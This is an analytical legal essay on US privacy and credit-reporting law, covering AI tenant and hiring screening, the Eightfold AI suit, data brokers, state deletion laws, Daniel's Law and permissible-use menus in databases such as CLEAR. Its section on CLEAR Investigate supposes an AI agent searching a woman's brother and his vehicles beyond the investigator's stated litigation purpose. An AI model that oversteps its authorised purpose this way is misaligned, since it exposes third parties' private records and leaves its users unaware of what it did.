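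A property management company that chooses tenants on a landlord's behalf uses the reports itself and has to certify its own purpose. An AI developer's duties depend on who has the account with the agency. If a landlord connects an agent to his own account, the report goes to him and the model only reads and summarises it. The developer is then supplying a tool and probably has no duties under section 607. A developer that buys the report itself and includes it in a monthly subscription looks like a reseller. Section 607(e) covers the resale of "any information in the report" as well as the report, so the developer couldn't avoid it by having the model rewrite the report as advice.

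Section 603 defines a reseller as a consumer reporting agency that combines information from other agencies' databases but keeps no database of its own from which it produces new reports. Some AI agents store information from one task and use it in the next. A developer whose agent stored the woman's eviction record and offered it to the next landlord would no longer meet that definition. It would have the full duties of an agency, including ensuring accuracy and disclosing to her what it held.

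The landlord can easily overlook his duty to send notices when software sorts the applicants. If he asks his agent for the three best of ten, he may never see the other seven names, but he has still turned those applicants down and owes each of them a notice if a consumer report contributed to the ranking. *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*, a 2026 Bloomberg Government commentary on the same problem in recruitment, argues that the duties can apply whether a recruiter, a set of fixed rules or a model makes the decision. In practice the landlord can comply only if the agent records which applicants it dropped and what it had read about them.

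### Files that an AI compiles

So far the landlord's agent has bought its report from a recognised agency. It could also compile one itself from court filings, social media and people-search pages, much as the agents in the previous section did for a few dollars. The main question in a lawsuit about job applicants is whether such a file is a consumer report.

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two Californians who had applied for jobs online, sued the recruitment software company Eightfold AI on 20 January 2026. Their complaint, *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), alleges that Eightfold collects data such as social media profiles, location, and internet and device activity on applicants who may never have heard of it. Its model then scores each applicant from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success". Eightfold has more than 100 customers, including Microsoft and Morgan Stanley, and the plaintiffs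 say that employers often discard low-scoring applicants before a person looks at their applications. The law firm Akin's summary of the case, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), adds that the software allegedly labels applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert".

The suit claims that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, not that they are biased. It argues that Eightfold therefore owed applicants the same disclosures and chance to correct errors that any background-check company owes them. The text of the Act initially supports this argument, because a score for likely success in a job bears on personal characteristics, and an employer uses it to decide whom to hire.

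Eightfold's defence focuses on the other half of the definition, whether it is a consumer reporting agency. In April 2026 it moved to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In its July reply, the company denied that it compiles dossiers from third-party sources or sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) supports the company's position, partly because Eightfold's public materials describe a software platform for employers.

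Those materials also help the applicants. The complaint quotes marketing in which Eightfold claims to have data on more than a billion people and to analyse public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. The TechTarget article concedes that marketing isn't sworn evidence, which applies equally to both sides. At this stage a judge has to assume that the applicants' factual claims are true, so a ruling on Eightfold's motion would settle what the law says about a company that does these things, but not whether Eightfold does them.

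Earlier cases favour software companies, though each differs from this one in a way that matters.

In 2015 a magistrate judge in California considered a LinkedIn feature that let employers find people who had worked with a job candidate. Mintz's *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn’s “Reference Searches” Function Is Not a Consumer Report* (2015) reports that the judge found the results outside the Act, reasoning that LinkedIn's members had supplied their work histories for publication. Eightfold similarly says that its platform runs on data that candidates intentionally share or that its customers provide. The applicants reply that nobody shares location data or browsing activity to get a job.

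In Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency. Fannie Mae had licensed software to lenders, and the court treated the lenders as the ones using it to assess borrowers. This is probably Eightfold's best precedent, and it binds the trial judge. The applicants will most likely answer that Eightfold contributes its own data to the evaluation as well as the software.

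Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims* (2022) reports a 2022 ruling on The Retail Equation, a company that rated customers' risk of fraud for shops. The court found that the scores were not consumer reports because they had no bearing on anyone's eligibility for credit, even though the company described itself as a consumer reporting agency. The same reasoning would not help Eightfold, because the Act also covers eligibility for employment. But the ruling shows that a company's description of itself doesn't determine whether it is a consumer reporting agency, so a company presumably can't avoid the Act just by calling itself a software company.

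The CFPB gave the clearest test in a 2024 circular, which the complaint quotes. The circular said that a developer of employment scores could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the report, or if it collected data on people to train the scoring algorithm. The CFPB rescinded the circular in 2025. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) points out that the statute has not changed and that the case will depend on how the court reads it.

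The case has moved from state to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the motion on 4 August 2026. According to Epstein Becker Green, she had not ruled by around the start of September. She also has to consider an exemption for information only about dealings between the person and the company making the report. That might cover an employer's notes on its own staff, but it fits poorly with data from LinkedIn and GitHub.

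The CFPB's old test gives workable answers for tenant screening. An agent that only checks the payslips the woman uploaded against the rent is a tool, and its developer could rely on Zabriskie. A developer that sells landlords a screening agent that also gathers eviction filings, old posts and neighbours' comments seems to differ from a background-check company only in speed. It would then have to verify its landlords and have them certify their purposes, as section 607(a) requires. A ruling for Eightfold because customers operate the software themselves would let such developers avoid these duties.

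The outcome is least certain for general-purpose agents. A landlord who asks an ordinary AI assistant to find out about an applicant compiles a file for his own use and does not furnish it to anyone else, so he is not a consumer reporting agency. The assistant's developer has not offered a screening product and may forbid this use in its terms. The developer could argue that it neither collected the information for eligibility decisions nor expected anyone to use it for that purpose. That argument weakens as such requests become routine and accumulate in the developer's logs.

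The Act is less likely to cover the stalker than a landlord, whatever the judge decides. The stalker is not choosing a tenant, an employee or a borrower, so a file that his assistant compiles from the open web is not a consumer report, and neither he nor the developer has to state a purpose. The Act binds him only if he seeks information from a company that collects it for such decisions.

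## Data brokers outside the credit reporting law

People-search sites typically state in their terms that they are not consumer reporting agencies, and they forbid customers to use their profiles to choose tenants, hire staff, or decide on credit or insurance. Because the Act's definition of a consumer report depends partly on how the information is used, a site that forbids every regulated use can argue that it sells no consumer reports and has no duty to verify its customers or ask why they want a profile.

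When a data broker outside the credit reporting law makes buyers promise not to use its data for purposes the law permits, it reverses a permissible-purpose rule. A landlord screening tenants has a purpose that Congress approved, but he has to promise not to act on it. A stalker can truthfully make the same promise and buy a woman's address, because he isn't choosing a tenant. The promise is usually a checkbox, which an AI agent can tick for either of them.

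### When the FTC rejects the disclaimer

The FTC has rejected disclaimers of coverage under the Fair Credit Reporting Act from companies that also marketed to employers and landlords. In 2012 Spokeo, a large people-search site, paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed profiles to recruiters and human resources departments for screening job applicants. Spokeo had changed its terms in 2010 to forbid uses that the Act covers, but the FTC alleged that it had done nothing to make sure its existing customers stopped those uses.

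A year later the FTC brought a case against Filiquarian Publishing, which sold phone apps for searching criminal records. The company warned that its apps did not comply with the Act and were not for screening employees, but it recommended them in advertisements to people who were hiring. In 2023 the sister sites TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate paid $5.8 million over similar allegations about screening employees and tenants. Instant Checkmate had already paid $525,000 in 2014.

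These cases all settled, so no court ruled on how much a disclaimer protects a company. The Kidd decision on CLEAR suggests that a company can stay outside the Act if it really collects its data for other purposes. The FTC's approach therefore works against a site that advertises to landlords but has little force against one that advertises to people looking for old friends or former partners, where a stalker would be an ordinary customer.

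### The CFPB's 2024 proposal

In December 2024 the CFPB tried to bring more of these businesses under the Act. Its *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2024) proposed that a company selling information about a person's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income would generally be a consumer reporting agency, however its customers used the information.

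The proposal also made disclaimers less useful to sellers of other kinds of data. If a buyer used information from a consumer reporting agency for a purpose the Act covers, the sale would count as a consumer report even without evidence that the seller knew or expected the information would be used that way. A site could no longer rely on a disclaimer telling landlords not to use it.

Another provision covered credit header data, the identifying part of a credit file, such as the name, addresses and birth date. Under the proposal, a credit bureau that had collected the woman's new address to prepare consumer reports would have needed a permissible purpose to sell it, even on its own. This provision would have helped her the most, because it applied to an address she had to give a bank, whether or not she posted anything online.

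The CFPB also proposed reading "assembling or evaluating" in the definition of a consumer reporting agency broadly enough to include collecting, retaining or verifying information. That reading would have made it harder for Eightfold to argue that it only supplies software, and harder for a developer whose agent stores what it finds about tenants to argue the same.

The CFPB based its case for the proposal on the harms of unchecked data sales. It warned that stalkers and domestic abusers can buy contact details for people who don't want to be found, scammers can buy financial data, and foreign governments can buy data on Americans. It also noted that Senator William Proxmire, who sponsored the 1970 Act, had expected computers to make personal files easier to get.

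Trade groups for credit bureaus and banks objected that the CFPB was rewriting the statute. Both sides have a plausible textual argument. An address alone arguably reveals little about a person's credit, character or way of living, but the statute covers information that a consumer reporting agency collected for eligibility decisions, and credit bureaus collect addresses to build credit files.

The opponents' practical objection was that fraud investigators and others rely on header data. The CFPB answered that companies could still use it to prevent fraud or verify identity in connection with a permissible purpose, such as a loan or rental application. This doesn't help an investigator who needs to serve court papers, because serving them isn't on the Act's list of purposes. Only Congress could have added it. Police would have lost less, because the Act already lets government agencies obtain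 names and addresses without a listed purpose.

Sellers also had reason to fear liability for their customers' lies. If a landlord ticked the box promising not to use the data to screen tenants and then did so anyway, the seller would have supplied a consumer report without any of the required checks. Supporters of the proposal could reply that this risk would make sellers check their customers.

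The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025, a few days after it withdrew the advisory opinion on permissible purposes. It said that new rules were not necessary or appropriate at that time. The disclaimer and the sale of header data are therefore unchanged, and the states have since made most of the new law on brokers.

### Registration and deletion in the states

State laws generally require data brokers to register with the government, and a few also require them to delete people's information on request. California has gone furthest with its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which lets a resident send one deletion request to every registered broker. The platform opened to the public in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests in August.

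A California resident enters identifying details such as email addresses. The state converts each one into a hash, a string of characters that is almost impossible to turn back into the original. A broker compares the hashes with its own records and may need only one match to find the person. If it finds her, it must delete the data it holds on her and stop selling it. If an email address matches several people, the broker must stop selling the data of everyone who uses that address, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Personal information and data brokers*.

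Brokers may keep public records, such as property ownership and voting records, after a deletion request through California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). DROP also does not cover data governed by the credit reporting and financial privacy laws. Someone who has moved can therefore use it to remove their profile from a people-search site, unless the site took their address from a public record. The credit bureaus will still have the address and can generally still sell it.

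Connecticut passed a similar law in May 2026. Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026) describes Connecticut as the second state to combine a registry with a central deletion system. Connecticut's rules for profiles made from public records are stricter than California's.

| | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Already in force | From 1 January 2027, for $2,500 a year |
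| Brokers process central deletion requests | Since August 2026 | From 1 October 2028 |
| Public records | Brokers may keep them | Exempt, unless a broker combines them into certain profiles or draws inferences from them |
| Penalty for ignoring a deletion request | $200 a day for each person | Up to $200 a day for each person |

Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut residents have also been able to ask companies directly to delete profiles that combine publicly available information. Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Enacts Omnibus Privacy Law* explains that this right covers profiles for sale, profiles posted free on public websites, and inferences drawn from the information. Grok and other chatbots quote such public pages, so a successful request removes the page as well as preventing the broker from selling the profile again.

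New Jersey's data broker law, which bans the sale of sensitive data, took effect in June 2026. Regulators postponed registration and its fee until spring, Law360 reports in *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*. They also agreed to consider complaints that the ban is unclear.

### Fines and missing brokers

California's fines have been small. In 2025 its privacy agency fined Accurate Append, a seller of contact data, $55,400 for failing to register. Background Alert, a people-search company, agreed to shut down until 2028 or pay $50,000. In January 2026 the agency fined S&P Global $62,600 for late registration. It also fined Datamasters $45,000. Datamasters had sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease and other conditions.

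Later in 2026 a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 over late registration and to honour DROP requests, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. At the statutory $200 a day, that is 182 days of penalties, which a large broker could treat as a business expense. Ignoring deletion requests could cost far more, because the penalty applies separately to each person. A broker that ignored deletion requests from 1,000 people for 45 days would face up to $9 million.

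Nobody knows how many brokers have never registered. In 2025 two privacy groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, compared the registries of four states. They found 291 companies that had registered elsewhere but not in California, 524 not in Texas, 475 not in Oregon and 309 not in Vermont. Some of these companies may have had no duty to register, since the states define brokers differently and a company may not handle data on residents of every state. The comparison also misses companies that have registered nowhere.

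Registered brokers often ignored requests before DROP. In 2025 a team at the University of California, Irvine, led by Elina van Kempen, asked all 543 brokers on California's registry for the data they held on one person. More than 40% never answered. Some of the others demanded personal details they hadn't previously held, to check the requester's identity. DROP should reduce both problems because brokers have to collect the requests from it, but it only reaches brokers that have signed up.

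### Nobody asks the buyer

These laws regulate what data a broker holds and what it discloses about itself. None of the duties in the table requires a broker to find out who a customer is or why he wants a profile. The California Privacy Protection Agency warns residents that brokers may sell to hate groups, hostile foreign governments and scammers, but the remedy it offers is deletion at the resident's request. A person at risk from a stalker has to know about DROP and use it before he searches for her.

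Vermont's 2018 law comes closest to a buyer test. It forbids anyone to acquire brokered data by fraud, or in order to stalk or harass someone. Brokers must state when they register whether they have a process for credentialing purchasers, but they need not have one. A newer California law requires brokers to report whether they have sold data in the past year to particular kinds of buyer, including foreign actors and developers of generative AI. This gives regulators a record of sales to AI companies, but only after the data has been sold.

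Researchers at Duke University tested how data brokers treat buyers when the law leaves that up to the brokers. Their 2023 report, which the CFPB cited in its proposal, covered data on US military personnel. The lead author was Justin Sherman, who later asked the chatbots about home addresses. The researchers contacted American brokers through two of their own websites, one with an American identity and the other with a .asia address and a connection in Singapore.

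Data brokers have sold names, home addresses and other details of individual service members, in some cases with information about their health, finances, religion and children. The price was as low as 12 cents a person, and buyers could limit an order to people near particular military bases.

The checks varied among sellers. One broker refused to sell because it could not verify the company. Another was willing to skip its identity check if the team paid by wire transfer instead of credit card. Companies could check buyers when they wanted to, but competitors could win the sale by skipping the check. The team approached too few brokers to estimate how common each practice was. But a buyer needs only one seller that doesn't check, and an agent can approach every broker on a registry in an afternoon.

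Federal law has since banned some of these sales. A 2024 Act bars brokers from selling sensitive data, including whether someone is in the armed forces, to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 covers more countries and requires contracts with other foreign buyers to forbid resale to the countries it covers. The Singapore connection alone would not block the Duke purchase today, but the contract would have to forbid such resale.

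Both measures depend on where the buyer comes from and who controls it, not on why the buyer wants the data. Neither applies to an American who wants a soldier's home address.

### The free-speech objection

Data brokers have challenged stronger state laws under the First Amendment, arguing that a profile made of true, lawfully obtained facts is protected speech. Spokeo and other people-search companies made that argument in a 2026 federal lawsuit against Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong. According to Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech*, they say the state's new deletion right singles out companies that publish publicly available material and imposes "draconian penalties" for speech.

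Before the suit, Tong's office had explained why it wanted the law. Nearly a third of the complaints in its latest privacy report involved businesses or data that the old law might exempt, including people-search sites that relied on the law's broad definition of public information. Singer, Hutnik and DeLorimier (2026) note in *Connecticut's Privacy Report Highlights Rising Expectations for Businesses* that the office again asked legislators to narrow that definition. The 2026 law narrowed it, so data that a company creates by combining public information with personal data no longer counts as public.

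The state's position is easiest to defend when the harm comes from combining public facts. A woman's name might appear in one county's court index and her new town in a friend's post. Neither would show a stalker where she lives, but a profile that combines them might. Data brokers can answer that journalists and biographers also combine public facts, and that a law aimed at the result restricts publishing.

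In 2020 a lawyer used people-search sites to find the home of federal judge Esther Salas, then shot and killed her son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. New Jersey responded with Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their families tell businesses to stop disclosing their home addresses and unlisted phone numbers. A business that doesn't comply within ten business days owes at least $1,000 for each violation.

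More than 19,000 people assigned their claims to Atlas Data Privacy, a company that sends these notices for them and sues. A broker that ignored a notice from each of them would face a minimum liability of over $19 million, far more than California's registration fines. The defendants in Atlas's cases range from The People Searchers to Zillow and Thomson Reuters. Several officers are suing in their own names, and allege that at least two of the people who stalked or threatened them found the officers' addresses on brokers' websites.

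The brokers argue that New Jersey's law restricts speech because of its content and cannot survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding test courts apply to such restrictions. FIRE, a free-speech group, notes in its case summary, *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC, No. 25-1555 (3d Cir.)*, that the law can forbid a company to print an address that remains available in public records. New Jersey answers that the law protects public servants and their families. Most states' attorneys general support it, according to Law360's case page, *Atlas Data Privacy Corp, et al v. We Inform LLC, et al*. EPIC (2025) also urged the court not to treat every data protection law as unconstitutional.

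In November 2024 a federal judge agreed with the brokers that the law regulates speech by its content, but upheld it as a privacy statute. He applied the test from Florida Star v. B.J.F., a 1989 case in which the Supreme Court ruled for a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a police report. Under that test, a state may punish the publication of true, lawfully obtained information only to serve an interest of the highest order. The judge also read the law as requiring proof of negligence, because he thought liability without fault would probably be unconstitutional.

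The brokers appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, which asked New Jersey's highest court whether the judge had read the statute correctly. In *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2026), decided on 12 August, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held that he had not. The legislature had deleted language resembling a negligence standard in 2022, so a business owes actual damages even if it missed the deadline through no fault of its own. The decision makes the law easier for Atlas to enforce but harder for the state to defend, because it rejects the reading the federal judge relied on.

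The state court left the constitutional question to the Third Circuit. The attorney general's office disagreed with the state court's reading but promised to keep defending the law, according to Wildstein's *N.J. Supreme Court says Daniel’s Law imposes liability without proof of fault* (2026). The Third Circuit refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the lawsuits during the appeal, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*. In April a federal court had upheld the law as it applies to political fundraising firms, as Bloomberg Law reported in *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026).

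A different appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version on 27 October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law*, reports that the judges thought the law held brokers liable in too many circumstances. The law let officials sue without first telling the broker to remove anything. Troutman Pepper Locke's *West Virginia’s Daniel’s Law Held Facially Unconstitutional* (2025) explains that the trial court had also objected that brokers could be liable without knowing they were doing wrong.

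The ruling doesn't bind the Third Circuit, and New Jersey can distinguish its law because it requires notice. A company that has received a letter and had ten business days to act usually knows what it is publishing. New Jersey's highest court refused to treat the notice as a substitute for negligence when it interpreted the statute, but the Third Circuit could still give the notice weight in deciding whether the law is narrow enough. Connecticut's deletion right also starts with a request, which should help the state in the Spokeo case, but the right covers far more people than Daniel's Law and so restricts far more publishing.

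A rule that tested buyers' purposes would raise a First Amendment problem. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped companies from using doctors' prescribing records for marketing while allowing other uses. A list of permissible purposes also allows some uses and forbids others. But the Court said that a law allowing disclosure in only a few narrow and well-justified circumstances would be a different case, and gave the federal health privacy law as an example. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld the credit reporting law's restrictions on selling marketing lists, partly because the lists concerned private matters and went to paying customers.

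A state would probably have a better chance of defending a purpose test for the sale of individual profiles than a ban on publishing them. Under the test, a seller could still provide an address to an investigator with court papers, and would have to refuse only buyers who had no acceptable reason. The test fits badly with sites that show addresses free to anyone, because a site cannot require a purpose from its readers and stay open to all. For those sites, the test would work much like a ban, and the state would again have to defend a restriction on publishing.

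## Commercial databases that ask users to pick a legal purpose

Some data brokers already make users choose a lawful purpose from a menu before they search. They do this because federal law restricts the driving licence and bank data in their databases. Their subscribers include police forces, insurers, debt collectors and law firms. Two of the largest sellers are LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a sister company of the legal research service, and Thomson Reuters, whose CLEAR database was at issue in the Kidd case.

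### Two laws behind the menus

The Driver's Privacy Protection Act makes 14 exceptions to its ban on releasing personal details from motor vehicle records. The exceptions, listed in the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on release and use of certain personal information* (2023), range from government functions and insurance claims to notifying owners of towed cars. Researchers may use the data but may not contact anyone in it. The Act originally let states release records for marketing unless drivers opted out, but since 2000 it has required drivers' consent.

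The exception for legal proceedings covers serving court papers and investigating before anyone has sued. The investigator looking for the woman in the earlier example therefore has a lawful purpose here, although serving papers is not on the credit reporting law's list.

The same list binds resellers, so a private database has to ask its users for a purpose. Anyone who knowingly obtains motor vehicle data for a purpose the Act doesn't permit can be sued for at least $2,500, which is more than the minimum under the credit reporting law. For 5,000 improper searches on different people, the minimum would be $12.5 million.

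The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA) governs what banks and other financial institutions may share. The U.S. Code's *Obligations with respect to disclosures of personal information* generally requires a bank to notify its customers and let them opt out before it gives their non-public information to an unrelated company. The bank can skip both steps for certain purposes, such as preventing fraud, complying with the law, or completing a transaction the customer requested. A company that receives the data may generally pass it on only to someone the bank could lawfully have given it to directly.

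Database sellers offer these exceptions to users as a second list of purposes to choose from. Congress wrote them to define when a bank may share a customer's information without consulting her, and they are a loose test of a stranger's reasons for looking her up. One of them covers preventing "actual or potential fraud, unauthorized transactions, claims, or other liability".

### Running a search

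According to *Permissible Uses*, a help page for LexisNexis Risk Solutions' anti-money-laundering product, users who sign in reach a page called "Terms For Use of Data", where they choose a permissible use under each Act. A third menu covers the Death Master File, a federal list of deaths. The choices appear at the bottom of the relevant search forms and stay in force until the user changes them.

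The purpose a user picks determines which records the search covers. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *DPPA Permissible Uses* explains that choosing a purpose under the driver's privacy law gives access to driving licence, vehicle and boat records, but only from states that recognise that use. A user who selects "I Do Not Have a Permissible Use" can't search those records at all. On the menu for the banking law, the same answer limits the search to data that law does not regulate, according to LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *GLBA Permissible Uses*. A user who admits to having no permissible purpose can still search and may well find an old address in a property record, but one who falsely claims a purpose can search more records.

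LexisNexis sets the options for each customer when it credentials the organisation, so an insurer's staff presumably never see the option for government agencies. Its support staff are not allowed to advise users on which purpose to choose. They tell anyone who is unsure to ask a manager or lawyer, or to select the option for no permissible use.

Since March 2024, government users have also had to say whether a search concerns parking, traffic or toll violations. Older saved alerts, which repeat a search automatically, stopped running until their owners answered the new question. An alert resembles a very simple agent because it keeps searching under a purpose that a person picked once.

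The banking menu leaves a lot of room for interpretation. LexisNexis lists finding beneficiaries and heirs as an example under four of its six purposes, and child support enforcement under three. *Permissible Uses*, a help page for LexisNexis' legal research service, forbids using the data to decide whether people qualify for credit, insurance, employment or similar things, so a landlord may not use it to screen a woman who has applied for his flat. He could easily think he may, because the examples of fraud prevention include due diligence on "potential or existing customers or applicants". The investigator can truthfully pick litigation, but a stalker who has an account only needs to click on a false purpose.

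### Purposes as codes

Businesses can also connect their own software to these databases. The menu choice then becomes a purpose code, a machine-readable label for why the user wants the data. Ping Identity's *TransUnion TLOxp Connector* (2024) explains how to link sign-up software to TLOxp, a lookup database owned by the credit bureau TransUnion. An administrator enters one code for each Act in the settings, next to the username and password. Ping Identity calls these codes "legal declarations". TransUnion must allow them for the customer's industry, and they determine the level of data access.

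The connector can run two kinds of search. One scores how well a name, address and birth date match TransUnion's records, which is close to the "match" or "no match" answer that would be enough to check a rental application. The other returns much of the person's record, including past names and people who have used the same Social Security number. The record in Ping Identity's example has 36 addresses. The same two codes cover both searches, so the stated purpose doesn't limit the software to the match score.

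A code can also be wrong by accident. FintechOS's *Permissible Uses*, a guide to a similar connection with LexisNexis, lists a number, name and description for each option. The description beside "Debt Recovery/ Fraud" covers vehicle recalls and emissions, while the one beside "Motor Vehicle or Driver Safety" covers checking details that a customer gave a business. The two descriptions appear to be swapped. A developer who relied on the guide could unknowingly declare the wrong purpose, and an AI agent that chose codes by reading it could repeat the mistake on every search.

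### What the seller checks

A menu by itself mainly controls the amount of data. The sellers surround it with other checks, and each one leaves something to trust.

| Check | What the seller does | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Vets the customer and issues logins | That the person at the keyboard is the authorised user |
| For what purpose | Limits the options and records the choice | That the choice is the real reason for this search |
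| How much data | Opens or closes whole sets of records | That the user needs what is in them |
| What happens afterwards | Keeps logs, audits customers and closes accounts | That the user does not misuse the data or pass it on |

Thomson Reuters (2026) says in its terms for motor vehicle and similar data that it stores each search with its date, the password entered and the permissible use indicated. Rick Gardner, the data protection officer of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told Vermont legislators in March that his company reviews customers before giving them access, restricts the data in its systems by permitted use, and audits customers afterwards, according to a transcript from Golden Dome VT (2026).

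The documented steps don't require a user who picks "litigation" to enter a case number. A reviewer can therefore see from the log that somebody claimed a lawsuit, but would have to ask the customer whether there was one.

Asking users to pick a legal purpose can fail to catch a prohibited use. According to the trial court's ruling in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters Corporation* (Furman, 2017), Georgia's public health department looked up Lindsay Kidd on CLEAR in 2014, when she was its top candidate for a job. The report wrongly listed a criminal conviction, and she lost the job. Thomson Reuters forbids using CLEAR for hiring and requires users to select a permitted use before searching, but a state department can usually choose "government agency" without much hesitation.

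Thomson Reuters had opened 46 investigations into this kind of misuse in just under four years. It closed ten accounts, cleared twelve subscribers and obtained new promises from the other 24. Judge Furman called the number minuscule next to more than 80,000 subscribers and over 100,000 searches a day. That comparison was reasonable for deciding whether the company compiled its data for uses such as hiring. It is much weaker evidence of how often users lie, because a false choice looks the same in the log as a true one. The figures also leave out criminals who get in with false companies or stolen passwords.

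### CLEAR Investigate

In early 2026 Thomson Reuters added an AI agent to its CLEAR database. The user types a question, and the system makes a plan, searches the company's data and selected websites, and writes a report with citations (Purcell, *CLEAR Investigate*). Thomson Reuters' *How agentic tools can speed up your investigative workflow in CLEAR* gives the example of a question about somebody's business interests and associates. The agent searches for the person, pulls business reports, checks sanctions lists and traces links between associates. It "anticipates the natural next steps in an investigation and takes them", so the user doesn't have to plan the searches. The agent's sources include vehicle information, according to Thomson Reuters' *The CLEAR difference in investigations*.

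Thomson Reuters does not explain in its public descriptions of CLEAR Investigate how the user's selection applies to the agent's steps. The agent works inside the ordinary CLEAR platform with the same login, and the company's terms require a permissible use for motor vehicle data, so the agent most likely searches under whatever use is already in force. A permissible use that a person picked for one search might therefore cover a dozen searches that the agent chose.

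*Drivers Privacy Protection Act (DPPA) Permissible Use Descriptions*, from a LexisNexis Accurint lookup product, tells human users that the purpose they select "will govern this entire session" and that they must select another if their purpose changes. This works only if someone notices the change. Suppose the investigator asks CLEAR Investigate for the woman's address to serve her with papers, and the agent then looks up her brother and his vehicles. The investigator may not learn of those searches until he reads the report.

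The search on her brother may be lawful. The driver's privacy law allows use "in connection with" a court case and, unlike the credit reporting law, does not tie the purpose to the person in the record. If the investigator can't find the woman, her brother's address may be a sensible lead. But if the agent already has her address and continues because a family link looked interesting, the search doesn't fit the litigation purpose well. The investigator might still avoid liability, since the driver's privacy law punishes people who "knowingly" obtain data for a forbidden purpose and he did not know about the search.

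Thomson Reuters' *CLEAR Investigate. Your questions answered* says that human experts review all the output and reach the final conclusions. This review may catch errors such as the false conviction in Kidd's report, but it does little to protect the brother's privacy, because the agent has already retrieved his records.

The audit trail is a better safeguard. Thomson Reuters' *CLEAR Investigate features* says that users can export the conversation, every search and report the agent ran, and the source documents. A supervisor could see that the agent strayed to the brother, and roughly when. The public descriptions also leave open whether the trail shows a permissible use beside each step, though the company's existing logs already have a place for one.

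A reviewer could also compare the conversation with the selected purpose. A person who selects "litigation" and then types "where is my ex-wife living now?" gives the seller reason to doubt the selection. Thomson Reuters' *AI investigation tool*, the main product page, mentions guardrails against objectionable content but no comparison of the question with the stated purpose. Users can delete their chat history at any time, and the default retention period is one year. The company's separate search log presumably meets the driver's privacy law's five-year record-keeping rule, but the conversation may be deleted long before the five years end.

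Some restrictions depend on the source of a record as well as on the user's purpose. Under Thomson Reuters' terms, customers may use California's sex offender registry only to protect a person at risk, and not in decisions about housing. An agent that combines twenty records into one paragraph would have to include each record's restrictions, or the reader won't know about them.

### Contracts that shut out other agents

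Some sellers have used contracts to restrict AI access. The core terms of LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2025) forbid customers to access a product with any "automated tool", or to let a large language model access the product or its content, unless the contract or the company's written approval allows it. Each username belongs to one named person. The company can demand a list of every person, server and application with access, which the customer must provide within 14 days. These terms may not apply to every LexisNexis product.

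A 2015 Thomson Reuters brochure advertised CLEAR searches on thousands of people at once and direct connections to a customer's own systems. CLEAR also let users save their permissible use as a preference. The objection therefore can't be to automation itself. In those arrangements, a person supplied the list of names or a fixed program decided when to search, so the seller could find out in advance what the software would do. A language model decides as it goes, and may send the results to a company that has no contract with the seller.

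Sellers also have commercial reasons for such a ban. The same LexisNexis terms forbid customers to build a competing product or train a model on the data. The ban makes the seller responsible for approving an agent before anyone connects it.

Enforcing the ban is harder because an agent that operates a web browser with an investigator's login can look much like the investigator, apart from its speed. An audit might find it, but LexisNexis generally limits itself to one audit of a customer a year. Somebody who breaks the ban also loses the records that an approved agent would produce, since the seller's log would show only a user who picked "litigation" and worked unusually fast.

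### Federal agencies and CLEAR

The most public argument about these databases in 2026 was about government users, who can mostly pick a legal purpose truthfully. The driver's privacy law lets any government agency use motor vehicle records "in carrying out its functions". Immigration enforcement is a function of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), so an ICE officer who picks "government agency" from the menu answers accurately.

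On 12 August, about two dozen groups, including Public Citizen and the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote to Thomson Reuters' chief executive, Steve Hasker. In the letter, EPIC's *End the Sale of Commercial Surveillance Products Circumventing Fourth Amendment Protections* (2026), they argue that the company sells agencies information that would otherwise require a warrant. They demand an end to those sales and ask the company to disclose every government contract involving CLEAR and publish an assessment of the product's effects on civil liberties.

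Thomson Reuters (2026) had already published a defence on 27 April in response to earlier press reports. It said that CLEAR contains no information that traditionally requires a warrant, and nothing about immigration status. It said that it checks whether customers have a valid legal use, monitors how they use the product, and suspends or cancels access for misuse. It also said that journalists had confused CLEAR with a separate licence plate product, and that its $22.8 million contract with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, does not include CLEAR.

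Thomson Reuters' *Our most frequently asked questions about CLEAR* confirms that ICE is a customer of the company, for investigations into matters such as terrorism, smuggling and child exploitation. It denies that government customers use CLEAR to track and deport undocumented people who have committed no crime. The "government agency" option would not help anyone check this denial, because it covers both smuggling cases and deportations.

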